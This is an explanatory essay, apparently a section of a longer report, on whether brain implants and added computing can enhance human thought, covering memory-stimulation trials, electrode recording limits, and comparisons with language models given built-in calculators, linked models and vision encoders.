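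A technical error made a better test of timing possible. Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023), in *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects*, stimulated the lateral temporal cortex in 47 patients, 14 of whom had been in the earlier study. For 13 of the 47, the error scrambled the classifier's training labels, so it learned nothing useful and triggered stimulation more or less at random. The 34 patients with working classifiers remembered more words when the device was on, and the other 13 did not. Because nobody had planned the comparison, the researchers' hopes are unlikely to explain the difference. But the patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, which may have differed in other ways.

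An earlier experiment by the same researchers, published in 2017 and described in the University of Pennsylvania's magazine Omnia, helps explain why timing would matter. Stimulation improved memory when it happened to arrive while the brain was in a poor state, and worsened memory when the brain was in a good one. If current were delivered at random moments, these effects could cancel out. This suggests that stimulation would do less for a brain that already works well, because such a brain spends less time in the states that stimulation helps.

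In a preprint, *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in 61 sessions with 50 patients, probably including many from the 2023 study. Stimulation timed by a classifier improved recall by 12.4% on average, while stimulation at random moments made no reliable difference. But nearly all the benefit went to people with poor memories. Patients who normally recalled less than 30% of the words improved by 21.5%, while those who recalled more improved by only 2.8%, which could have been chance.

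Part of this difference might be a statistical illusion. A patient who happens to do badly on the lists without stimulation will seem both to have a poor memory and to improve when the device comes on. But the same illusion should have appeared in the sessions with random stimulation, and there the link between poor memory and improvement was weak and not significant. So most of the effect is probably real, though only 22 sessions used random stimulation.

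The location of the stimulation matters as well as its timing. Patients in the 2023 study gained most when the electrodes were close to white matter. Zhang and colleagues used brain scans of healthy people to estimate where the fibres near each electrode lead, and the gains were larger when they led to areas that people use to learn words. Presumably the current spreads along these fibres and affects a whole network. One site near the right fibres may therefore help more than several poorly placed ones, which would be useful to know before adding thousands of channels.

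Omnia reports that in another study by Kahana's group, eight patients with a history of moderate or severe brain injury recalled 19% more words with closed-loop stimulation. The study was small and the patients also had epilepsy, but the researchers counted recall over entire lists, including the words that came without stimulation. The result therefore meets one of the conditions for a real improvement, that gains on some words outweigh any losses on others.

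### Devices that learn what works

A device that copies successful brain activity can't go beyond it, and a device that interrupts lapses can only prevent lapses. Rao's neural co-processor, which uses its emulator to learn what stimulation works best, is more ambitious, and Rao lists augmenting brain function among its goals, alongside rehabilitation. In principle, this training could find a pattern of stimulation that the brain would never have produced by itself and that worked better than anything it did produce.

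The published test is much more modest. *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* connected a co-processor to a computer model of the cortex as it controls grasping, and explored how training could restore a lost function. It also examined what happens when the modeled brain changes while the device is learning, as a real brain would. The co-processor can keep updating its stimulation to follow such changes.

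Researchers can run a simulated cortex for as many trials as they like, because it never gets tired or has a seizure. In their 2024 experiment, Roeder and colleagues could get only about 112 trials from each patient, which was the most the patients could comfortably do. An emulator trained on a few hundred trials will make mistakes, and the co-processor will then learn to exploit them, choosing stimulation that works in the emulator but not in the brain. Someone who wore the device all day would provide far more data, if the device could detect from their ordinary activities whether it was helping.

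A co-processor for reasoning would also have the same problem as tsvibt's search for a useful computation, because any score good enough to train the co-processor could be used to train a machine that works without a brain.

### Borrowing another brain

If nobody knows what an added computer should compute, another brain might do the computing instead. In 2015 Miguel Nicolelis's group, which also made the infrared rats, linked the touch cortices of several rats and gave them problems such as telling patterns of stimulation apart. The linked rats did as well as single rats or better. But combining several noisy answers usually gives a better one, even when the answers come from unconnected brains, so the result doesn't show that the rats shared anything like a thought.

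In 2019, Rao and his collaborators linked the brains of three people without surgery. The three played a simplified version of Tetris in which two of them could see the whole screen and the third, who controlled the falling block, couldn't see where it had to fit. To say whether to rotate the block, each of the first two looked at one of two flashing lights, one meaning "yes" and the other "no". Electrodes on their scalps picked up each answer, and a magnetic pulse to the third player's visual cortex made that player see a flash of light for "yes" and nothing for "no". The third player weighed the two answers and decided whether to rotate the block.

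Each message contained at most one bit and took seconds to send, so each sender transmitted well under one bit per second. The players could have said "rotate it" out loud in a fraction of the time. The experiment shows that people can use a signal delivered straight to the brain to make a joint decision, and the third player could learn which sender was more reliable. But the flash only stood for an answer that someone else had worked out. Judging by Kirsh and Maglio's measurements, players can already turn a Tetris block very well with an ordinary button.

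### Has any healthy person gained?

None of the implant studies included a healthy person. Researchers rely on patients with epilepsy because they need electrodes implanted anyway. Surgeons place the electrodes where the seizures might be, which is rarely the ideal place for improving memory. The patients are also taking medication or have just cut down on it. Because they leave hospital within weeks, the experiments measure recall over minutes and can't show whether someone would remember more of their life after a year with the device.

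The results that most plausibly show enhancement come from the six patients with normal memory in the 2022 study and the monkeys without cocaine. However, the patients in Zhang's analysis who recalled more than 30% of the words hardly improved. These findings could both be right, because the two kinds of device work differently. A good way to find out would be to test the live hippocampal model and the lapse detector in the same patients, on the same task and in random order, though finding enough people would take many hospitals. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a recent review, calls current approaches to memory implants "still largely exploratory".

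Researchers have also tested stimulation from outside the skull on healthy volunteers, and some report that it made their memories more accurate. *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation* (Riddle, 2026) discusses a meta-analysis by Badillo Goicoechea and colleagues of transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil on the scalp activates the cortex beneath it. The hippocampus is too deep for the coil to reach, so experimenters stimulate areas near the surface that connect to it. Badillo Goicoechea and colleagues conclude that this selectively improves memory for events. The coil delivers trains of pulses and computes nothing from the person's thoughts. If it can improve a healthy memory, better recall with an implant would not by itself show that the implant's computing was responsible. Experimenters would need to compare the implant with equally strong stimulation that involved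 no computing, as they did in patients with random pulses and mislabelled classifiers.

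## How much can an interface carry, and what limits it?

The corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, is often said to contain more than 200 million axons, though tsvibt, who cites the figure, cautions that it is only a claim. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 195,000 of those axons.

An interface can still be useful if it carries far less than the corpus callosum. Two electrodes were enough to give blind rats a compass, and about 20 can carry speech to a deaf person. The imaginary calculator implant would need very few channels if engineers knew the brain's code for numbers. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so 14 on-off channels could send any pair to the chip, and another 14 could return the product.

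Nobody has a comparable calculation for improving thought in general. tsvibt guesses that it would take more than a million connections within one brain, based only on the argument that the brain already has so many long-range connections that a noticeable increase would have to be large. But a million is only 0.5% of 200 million, so the same argument could equally support a much higher number. For linking two people's brains, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* guesses that about a hundredth of tsvibt's number might be enough. Other enthusiasts think a device would need a few hundred million connections to communicate with the brain as the brain's own parts do with each other.

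No experiment supports any of these numbers, which differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Researchers could take implants that already help people, switch off channels at random, and measure how much of the benefit remains. If a device with 1,000 channels worked just as well with 500, adding another 1,000 of the same kind would probably achieve little.

### Devices in late 2026

Neuralink's electrodes sit on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex (Business Today, *Control computers with your thoughts*). In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin a "pivotal" trial in patients with the paralysing disease ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Neuralink says more than 30 people have taken part in its work. Seven of them had surgery at one London hospital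 in late 2025 (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). The implant remains experimental. The company has not announced how many people the new trial will include (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

Other companies use similar numbers of channels or far fewer. Precision Neuroscience lays roughly 4,000 electrodes on the brain's surface, and Paradromics uses about 1,600 to decode speech. Synchron puts about 16 inside a blood vessel in the brain, which is much less invasive. All of these devices are meant to read from the brain. Science Corporation's PRIMA, with 378 pixels, writes to the nervous system, but in the retina rather than the brain. Merge Labs hopes to use molecules and ultrasound to reach hundreds of millions of connections or more, but it doesn't yet have a device that does this.

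About a thousand electrodes may already be enough for moving a cursor. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects Neuralink's own announcements, reports that several participants reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse. Zheng and Meister estimate a similar rate for human behaviour in general, so they would presumably expect more electrodes to add little. But Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, think fine coordinated movements and nuanced expression will probably require recording from several orders of magnitude more neurons than current devices do.

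### How far an electrode can reach

Neurons right beside an electrode produce spikes of between 0.1 and 1 millivolt, but the signal fades quickly with distance. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, use measurements in which it shrinks by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The greatest distance at which an electrode can detect a neuron is then roughly

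distance = 28 micrometres × ln(signal/noise)

where the signal is that of a neuron touching the electrode. With a ratio of 100, the electrode can detect neurons up to about 130 micrometres away. An electrode ten times as good would reach only about 190 micrometres. Better electronics can't make up for having too few electrodes, because each one will always be limited to its immediate surroundings.

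Marblestone and colleagues calculate that putting every neuron in a mouse's brain within reach of an electrode would take about 130,000 electrodes, spaced about 150 micrometres apart. At the same spacing, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would need about 350 million. That is about the size of the largest informal estimate for enhancement, but there is no obvious reason why an implant would have to cover the entire brain.

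Each of the mouse's 130,000 electrodes would pick up about 800 neurons at once, and software would have to work out which neuron had produced each spike. A formula by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, limits how well any software could do this:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the most information the electrode's signal can carry per second, B is the range of frequencies it covers, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For the more distant half of the 800 neurons, Marblestone and colleagues take B as 10,000 cycles per second and S/N as about 15.7, so C is about 40,000 bits per second. Reporting whether each of those 400 neurons had fired in each millisecond would require 400,000 bits per second.

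Neurons are silent most of the time, so a perfectly efficient code could compress the report of their activity to about 20,000 bits per second. But spikes are far from an efficient code, because those from different neurons look similar and often overlap. Kaszás and colleagues find that recent devices can usually distinguish no more than about three neurons per electrode. Recording separate signals from a million neurons would therefore probably require at least 300,000 electrodes.

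### Killing neurons to record from them

Pushing an electrode into the brain destroys tissue. Kaszás and colleagues measure this with the "butcher number", the number of neurons a device destroys for each neuron it records. They calculated it from the size of each probe and its insertion tools, so the figures below are estimates, not counts of dead cells.

| Device | Neurons recorded | Neurons destroyed | Butcher number |
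|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array (rigid needles) in people | 80 | 23,040 | 288 |
| Neuropixels (slim silicon probe) in people | 202 | 1,750 | 8.7 |
| Flexible probes with 1,024 electrodes in mice | 1,355 | 3,154 | 2.3 |

The butcher number would have to fall below 0.05 before researchers could record nearly every neuron without badly disturbing the tissue. An implant that recorded only a million neurons would not need so low a number. If it destroyed 2.3 neurons for each one it recorded, 2.3 million would be lost, or about 0.003% of the brain's 86 billion. Recording a million neurons with Utah arrays would destroy 288 million, or 0.3%.

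The damage would be worse than those percentages suggest, because it would all fall on the tissue the implant was supposed to work with. The flexible probes in the table recorded 987 neurons within a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and inserting them destroyed at least 4% of that tissue. To record a million neurons at that density, surgeons would have to fill about a cubic centimetre of cortex with some 65,000 shanks, the thin strips that carry the electrodes. No one knows how the brain would react to so many. Kaszás and colleagues cite a study in which just sixteen carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick, caused a measurable immune response.

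Thinner shanks would do less damage, but they bend. If each shank carried one electrode, recording every neuron in a cubic millimetre while taking up no more than 1% of its volume would require shanks no more than 0.6 micrometres thick. A surgeon can't push a shank thinner than about 5 micrometres into the cortex without support. Stiffness depends on the fourth power of thickness, so a 0.6-micrometre shank would be nearly 5,000 times less stiff than a 5-micrometre one. Surgeons therefore insert flexible probes on a rigid wire, which they then withdraw. The electrodes in the table were only 1 micrometre thick, but the 25-micrometre wires that carried them in did most of the damage.

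Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues are more hopeful in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron* (2019). They conclude from rough calculations about materials, noise, space and heat that engineers should be able to build rigid electrodes that record essentially every neuron in the cortex. Their design uses slender diamond shafts, and they judged it feasible for rodents and small primates, according to UC San Diego's *Wired to Think*. Partha Mitra, a team member, argued that it can't violate any law of physics, since brains already pack huge numbers of axons into a small space.

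Mitra is right about the physics, but axons grow into place as the brain develops, whereas electrodes have to be pushed through tissue that has already formed. Kaszás and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that thousands of rigid shanks could record most neurons, because inserting them would cause inflammation. The dispute is about biology, and experiments with a few thousand very thin shanks in one animal could do a lot to settle it. It also concerns recording nearly all neurons, so an implant that records fewer might work even if Kaszás and colleagues are correct.

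### Scars and loose threads

The damage continues after surgery. The brain's immune cells treat an electrode as a foreign body, and scar tissue forms around it. Most neurons can disappear from a zone extending up to 100 micrometres on each side of a rigid probe. This loss is especially bad for recording because the electrode could detect those neurons best. By the formula above, a neuron 100 micrometres away gives a signal less than 3% as strong as one touching the electrode.

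Soft, thin probes cause much less scarring, and some have recorded from single neurons for a year. But they can still move. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled back after surgery. Neuralink says, according to Tesla Mag, that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that its device has caused no serious adverse events.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims or compare one company's record with another's. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that studies are small, some include the same patients, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe. Reported harms include losing functions that participants had come to depend on. A healthy person who built their working life around an implant would face this risk too, and someone who received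 one at 30 might want it to last for 50 years.

### Heat, power and data

An implant's electronics give off heat, which blood flow has to carry away. Marblestone and colleagues cite common guidelines that limit the warming of nearby tissue to 2°C and the heat from an implant to 40 milliwatts per square centimetre of its surface. One system with only 96 channels came close to the second limit. Under that limit, a device with ten square centimetres of surface could give off 400 milliwatts, which allows 0.4 milliwatts per channel for 1,000 channels but only 0.4 microwatts per channel for a million.

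The implant also has to get its data out. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, a million neurons produce a billion bits per second. Compression helps a great deal, because a neuron that fires five times a second has only a 0.5% chance of firing in any given millisecond. If p is that chance, the information in its activity is at most

H = −1,000 × [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits per second

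which comes to about 45. A million such neurons would then need only about 45 million bits per second, which an ordinary home internet connection can handle.

But the implant or an outside computer has to find the spikes before they can be compressed. Assuming 10,000 measurements a second of 10 bits each, the raw voltage from one electrode takes about 100,000 bits per second, so a million electrodes would produce 100 billion. If the implant sends all of this out, it needs an extremely fast wireless link. If it finds the spikes itself, the extra processing produces heat inside the skull. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that radio would use too much power to transmit the activity of a whole mouse brain. They think infrared light or ultrasound might do better, since a device could send many separate beams side by side.

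Cables could bring in power and take out data without these wireless problems, but they would leave a permanent opening in the skin that could let in infections.

Marblestone and colleagues estimate that electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to record from a whole mouse brain at once. Physics allows that much improvement, since the chips of 2013 used more than 10,000 times as much energy per bit as their estimate of the practical minimum. It therefore looks as if better chips could solve the heat problem, though they would not reduce the damage from insertion.

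### Stimulation reaches more than its target

Writing to the brain is less precise than reading from it. When an electrode picks up signals from several neurons, software can often separate them afterwards, but it can't undo the effects of a pulse of current, which acts on all the excitable tissue it reaches. Mouse cortex has about 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a pulse that activated everything within 100 micrometres of the electrode would make nearly 400 neurons fire together. It could also excite passing axons, whose cell bodies may be far away.

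Putting the electrodes closer together doesn't necessarily help, because their effects begin to overlap. If each pulse spreads 100 micrometres in every direction, electrodes must be at least 200 micrometres apart to affect separate groups of neurons. A square centimetre then has room for 2,500 in a single layer, and a million would need 400 square centimetres. Engineers could fit more by stacking electrodes at several depths or using weaker currents. But scar tissue makes weak currents less effective, and because the brain moves slightly, a rigid electrode may not always stimulate the same cells.

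PRIMA shows that stimulation can be fairly precise in the retina. Patients' sight was as sharp as its pixel size allowed, so current from one pixel can't have spread much into the next. But the retina is a thin sheet with its cells in orderly layers, and PRIMA's chip lies flat against it. In the cortex, neighbouring neurons often do quite different things.

This matters more for added computing than the number of recording channels does. A brain that has to learn what a device's signals mean may be able to do so even if each signal activates a few hundred neurons, since the infrared rats learned to use very crude stimulation. Such imprecision would be a much bigger problem for a device that tries to reproduce the brain's own patterns. Suppose a thought normally involves one in every hundred neurons in a small patch of cortex. An electrode that makes the whole patch fire can't produce that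 pattern, even if the computer has correctly identified which neurons should be active.

One way to insert less metal is to attach living cells to a device and let them grow connections into the brain, which might form synapses with individual neurons. Kaszás and colleagues call these "biohybrid" approaches promising, but say the approaches have not yet overcome the main obstacles to a large working interface.

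### How long until a million?

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once with wired electrodes had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from 1,024 to a million takes

log₂(1,000,000 / 1,024) ≈ 9.9 doublings

or about 70 years at that rate.

Progress may have become faster since then. In 2013, Marblestone and colleagues gave about 250 as the number of neurons that electrode arrays could record, and a 2022 paper described flexible probes that recorded 1,355. That would be one doubling every 3.7 years, and at that rate a million is about 37 years away. But two points are too few to establish a trend, especially when the first is a typical figure and the second is close to a record. The newsletter Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) describes more new firms and venture funding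 than in any other product category it had covered in 25 years, so the old rate may well be too pessimistic.

Both forecasts are based on records from laboratory animals, so they aren't really about implants for people. A device for patients has to be safe for years, not just work for a few hours. The number of channels also differs from the number of neurons recorded, since an electrode may detect three neurons or none.

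Some much larger numbers come from methods that would be hard to turn into an implant. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reports spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once, but they came from a piece of mouse retina laid on a chip. According to *Multiregion neuronal activity*, one optical method might follow up to a million neurons, but it would measure each only about twice a second. Spikes last about 2 milliseconds, so the method would miss their timing.

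The trend also doesn't cover stimulation, which has no comparable record of doubling. And even with recordings from a million neurons, an engineer would still have to work out what to compute from them. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected advances in molecular biology to shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it.

### The computer can be somewhere else

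None of these limits applies to the computing itself, because the computer doesn't have to be inside the skull. It could be in the user's pocket or in a data centre in another city. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a computer 1,000 kilometres away adds

2 × 1,000 km / 200,000 km per second = 0.01 seconds

or 10 milliseconds, to each exchange. Network equipment and the calculation would add more.

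A person would hardly notice a 10-millisecond delay when asking for the product of two numbers or a warning about a chess move. Selecting a button in Tetris takes about 20 times as long. Some closed loops need faster responses. The device that rewired monkeys' motor cortex delivered its pulses a few milliseconds after each spike, because Hebb's rule depends on close timing. A distant computer would respond too late for that, so the fastest part of the loop would have to run on a chip in or near the head, while slower and heavier computation could run elsewhere.

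The same delay could be a serious nuisance for a digital mind. A processor that performs a billion steps a second completes 10 million of them in the 10 milliseconds it waits for an answer from 1,000 kilometres away. If an upload ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, that wait would feel like 10 seconds. If it used some computing constantly, it would have good reason to keep that computing on the same machine, where the delay could be thousands of times shorter.

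## What happens when extra computing is built into an artificial system?

Yudkowsky and Sotala made their case for minds in general. In artificial networks, engineers can build a calculator into a language model, or let the model call one as a tool, and compare how many answers it gets right each way. A comparison like this is very hard to make in brains.

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. A stack of layers then revises these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens through a process called attention, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The lists passed between layers are the model's internal activations, or hidden states. They are the nearest equivalent of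 the brain activity that electrodes record, though the comparison concerns only performance and doesn't require the model to be conscious.

To use a tool, a model writes a request, such as a line of code. Another program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads. This is much like a person typing into a calculator and reading the display. A built-in module instead directly reads the model's hidden states, changes them, or does both.

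### Calculators inside language models

In *OccamLLM*, Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues (2024) attached a ten-operation calculator to Llama 3 8B without changing the model itself. After the model writes "21 × 73.57 =", a small trained network reads the hidden states and selects an operation, in this case multiplication. An ordinary program takes the latest numbers from the text, and the calculator multiplies them. A second small network, the switch, reads the hidden states and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the calculator's answer of 1,544.97 goes into the text. Otherwise the model writes its own next token. Without the calculator, Llama 3 8B answered 1,549.17.

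This design is only partly built in. The hidden states determine whether to use the calculator and which operation to perform, but the numbers come from the text and the answer goes back into it.

Dugan and colleagues compared it with plain Llama 3 8B and with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. They tested GPT-4o both alone and with permission to write and run code. The addition, multiplication and division problems used seven-digit numbers.

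| Task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with built-in calculator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 44.9% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Division | 35.3% | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| Average of nine operations | 14.0% | 100% | 39.5% | 99.8% |

The built-in calculator and the external code were almost equally accurate. They differed more in speed. GPT-4o wrote more than 54 tokens per problem on average when it used code, while the built-in calculator answered in a single step. But the two systems used different language models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of building the calculator in.

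The calculator made little difference on word problems with easy arithmetic, because most of the difficulty was in the reasoning. Amdahl's law would predict this, since improving one part of a task helps little when that part is a small share of the whole. GPT-4o often did worse on these problems with code than without it. The built-in system's average score across all the word problems and other mathematical tests was close to that of GPT-4o with code in the first version of the paper, and higher in the published version.

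The connection also had some practical problems. The language model sometimes added extra digits to the calculator's answer, so Dugan and colleagues inserted a line break after every result. Unfamiliar expressions, such as fractions and percentages, sometimes triggered the calculator when it couldn't help.

In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) build a Gated Calculator into Llama 3.1 8B. It sits after an early layer and runs once, when the user's question ends. A trained input network finds the tokens that contain the numbers and the operation, and estimates each digit. The calculator takes the most probable digits and computes the exact result. A trained output network then uses that result to change the hidden states of the tokens that follow. A gate controls the size of each change and can reduce it almost to zero when a question involves no arithmetic. The model writes the answer without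 producing any intermediate text.

On a standard test with numbers of up to five digits, the model with the Gated Calculator got 99% right. The same base model scored 70% when Dietz and Klakow gave it the same number of new trainable parameters but no calculator. On multiplication, the model scored 99% with the calculator and 22% without it, so the extra training can't explain the gain.

The format of the numbers mattered a great deal. Llama 3.1 splits 12345678 into "123", "456" and "78", grouping the digits from the left. When Dietz and Klakow lined numbers up from the right, as people do on paper, the module often failed to learn. Lining them up from the left solved the problem. The infrared rats also learned fastest when the layout of the signal matched a map their brains already had.

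Dietz and Klakow didn't test their module, the Gated Calculator, against a model that calls an external calculator. They argue that theirs is faster but concede that external tools are just as reliable and can handle numbers of any length, whereas theirs has a fixed limit.

These arithmetic scores are now partly out of date. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that leading models can multiply much better if they reason at length first, but that they then use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The paper proposes writing each number as one token in the binary format that computers use. According to its 2026 version, even small models can then learn to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. A better number format may therefore achieve much of what an attached calculator does.

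### Joining two trained models

Engineers can also attach a second language model. In *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024), Bansal and colleagues joined two trained models, A and B, without changing the original weights of either. A trained linear translation converts A's hidden states to the length B uses. Cross-attention then uses B's hidden state as a query to pick out the most relevant of A's translated states, and the result corrects B's state. This is close to the mostly linear translator that Millidge imagined between a brain and an artificial module, except that both sides are artificial.

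Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, ran two models side by side and connected them in both directions at every token. One model answers the user. The other can use a calculator, but its text never reaches the first model, so the result can arrive only through the hidden states. Each connection follows the rule

new state = (1 − σ) × old state + σ × translated signal

where σ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the receiving model ignores the signal, and at 1 the signal replaces its state completely. A small trained network sets σ from the receiving model's own state. In one example, σ for the signal back to the first model stayed near zero until the calculator returned a result, and then rose sharply.

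Flamant and colleagues connected a very small model to a second copy of itself that had a calculator, which raised accuracy on arithmetic from 36.2% to 96.5%. That result came from the best of 890 ways of wiring the layers together, so it overstates the typical gain, but 95% of the wirings beat the plain model. When they trained the same connection with the second model bypassed, accuracy reached only 48.0%, so most of the gain came from the second model and its calculator.

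The connection took a lot of training. In a version that learned only multiplication, accuracy stayed at zero for 28,000 examples and then jumped to between 40% and 60% within another 8,000. During the flat period, the second model was learning to send the right numbers to the calculator, but the answers had not yet improved. If an implant for reasoning learned in the same way, the roughly 112 trials that Roeder's patients could comfortably do would be too few to show any progress.

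The joined models also got worse at ordinary school-level word problems. The plain model scored 49.6% and the best arithmetic wiring 39.1%, and none of the 890 wirings matched the plain model. Flamant and colleagues suspect that the incoming signals disturbed reasoning the model already did well. Dietz and Klakow found no such harm from their gated module, but they tested it only on questions easy to recognise as non-arithmetic.

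The gain was similar on logic puzzles. A small model solved 37.5% alone and 64.7% when Flamant and colleagues joined it to a copy that could use a logic solver. When they told the model in words how to call the solver, it produced no working requests in 1,000 puzzles. However, they had trained the connection but not trained the model to write requests, and they expect that doing so would probably close the gap. On competition mathematics, a joined system of larger models scored 62.5%, well below the 81.6% that one of those models reached by reasoning at length on its own.

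### Giving a language model sight

The most widely used form of built-in computing is vision. In a vision-language model, an image encoder, which is a network trained on pictures, turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers. A trained connector converts these lists into the format of the language model's hidden states, and they enter the model alongside the words of the question. These models show what happens when a new kind of perception is added to a system that developed without it, although they lack Yudkowsky's modality for code.

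Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested whether such models use what their encoders detect. In one task, a dot marks a point in one picture, and four labelled dots mark possible matches in another picture of the same scene, from a different angle or in different light. The researchers first read the encoder's output directly and chose the dot whose numbers were most like those of the original point. Then they asked the joined model the question in words, and finally they repeated the question with a blank image. The table gives the results for DINOv2, the encoder that did best on most of the tasks.

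| Task | Encoder read directly | Joined model | Joined model with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in a changed scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Find the same part on a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Find a part with the same use | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Judge which object is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match an artistic style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Spot the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

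Guessing would give 25% on the first three tasks, so the joined model did about as well as it would have without seeing the images. It also chose certain answer letters more often than others, and these were mostly the same when the image was blank.

The comparison is a little unfair to the joined model, because the researchers knew which points to compare when they read the encoder, while the language model had to work this out from the question. They also trained a separate program to read out depth. But misunderstanding the question doesn't seem to be the main problem, since adding trained prompts to it helped only slightly. Fu and colleagues could also still recover the visual information from most of the language model's layers, so it wasn't lost on the way in. When they trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number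 of parameters in each case, training the language model generally helped most.

Later work has found the same problem in other models. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of another's occurred even though the model had encoded the evidence it needed. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that the evidence was readable in the middle layers but had little effect on the answer until the last layers. Such estimates depend on probes, small programs trained to read information from hidden states. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that researchers need control tasks to interpret a probe's accuracy, presumably because a probe can learn to solve a problem that the model has not solved. This worry applies less to Fu and colleagues' matching tasks, where they compared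 the encoder's numbers directly.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) blame the training, which focuses on turning images into words. A model trained this way can reason about a dog or a bicycle, but it has trouble with a shape that has no name. If they are right, a model with built-in sight often gets little benefit from details that a caption would leave out.

The problem doesn't seem permanent. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy without training by masking the image so that the relevant regions stood out. *VLM3* reports that ordinary vision-language models can match specialised vision systems at judging depth and matching points, given suitable training data and a consistent way of referring to points in text. Connecting an encoder therefore makes the information available, but the language model may still have to learn how to use it. Similarly,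 a brain implant might not improve thinking just by delivering more signals.

### More steps before answering

A language model can also do more computing without an attached module. An ordinary model sends every token through the same number of layers, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a difficult sum. Models usually do extra computing by writing out their reasoning, which makes the text longer.

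In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues trained a model to repeat a block of layers before producing each token. Each repetition revises the model's hidden state without generating any text. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) uses a similar design and points out that users can increase the number of repetitions after training without adding parameters or lengthening the text.

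Geiping and colleagues report that extra repetitions dramatically improved performance on reasoning tasks, though they call their model a proof of concept. They also found that the hidden state converges, and that how fast it does so depends on the context. Once it has settled, further repetitions can't change the answer.

A simple method for finding the square root of 2 behaves in the same way. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces the guess with the average of itself and 2 divided by itself. The guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.41422, and the true value is about 1.41421. Three repetitions remove nearly all the error, and a hundred more would hardly help. A network is less reliable than this method because its hidden state could settle on a wrong answer, and then extra steps wouldn't help.

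### Built in or called as a tool?

None of the calculator experiments trained the same model to use the same calculator both through written requests and through a built-in connection. Dugan and colleagues compared different language models, Dietz and Klakow compared the two methods only by argument, and Flamant and colleagues did not train the tool-using model. A fair test would cost relatively little. Researchers could train half the copies of one model to write calculator requests and the other half to use a built-in connection, with the same examples for both groups. They could then compare accuracy, speed and any losses on other tasks.

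The existing results suggest that a built-in calculator would be about as accurate as an external one, because the calculation is exact in both cases. With either, the model can send the wrong numbers or use the calculator at the wrong time. The built-in calculator should be faster, but if a 1,000-token solution contains one calculator request of 54 tokens, replacing the request with a single step shortens the solution by only about 5%. The saving would be large for a task that needed hundreds of small calculations. An external calculator is easier to replace, and people can read the requests the model sends to it.

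Dietz and Klakow make a stronger argument for building in a calculator from the start. They argue that a model trained without one learns to make plausible guesses at arithmetic, and that this habit interferes with using a calculator added later. When they gave their module a trainable path around the calculator, its accuracy fell, perhaps because the model learned to rely on the quicker but less accurate path. A model that had exact arithmetic throughout its training might learn to use it as a step in more complex reasoning. They haven't tested this, and it is too late to give an adult brain a calculator from the start.

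### What brains lack

Engineers can read every number in a model's hidden states exactly and overwrite any of them. No brain implant comes close to doing either. Even with that access, Flamant and colleagues' joined models got worse at word problems.

Artificial networks also learn by gradient descent, which calculates how much each adjustable weight contributed to an error and changes it accordingly. Nobody can make that calculation through living tissue, which is why Rao's co-processor needs an emulator. The Gated Calculator has a small version of the same problem because its arithmetic works on definite digits, which block the calculation. Dietz and Klakow therefore had to supply the correct numbers and operation for every training example. Those labels are easy to supply for "324 times 87,332", but nobody could supply them for a philosopher's thoughts.

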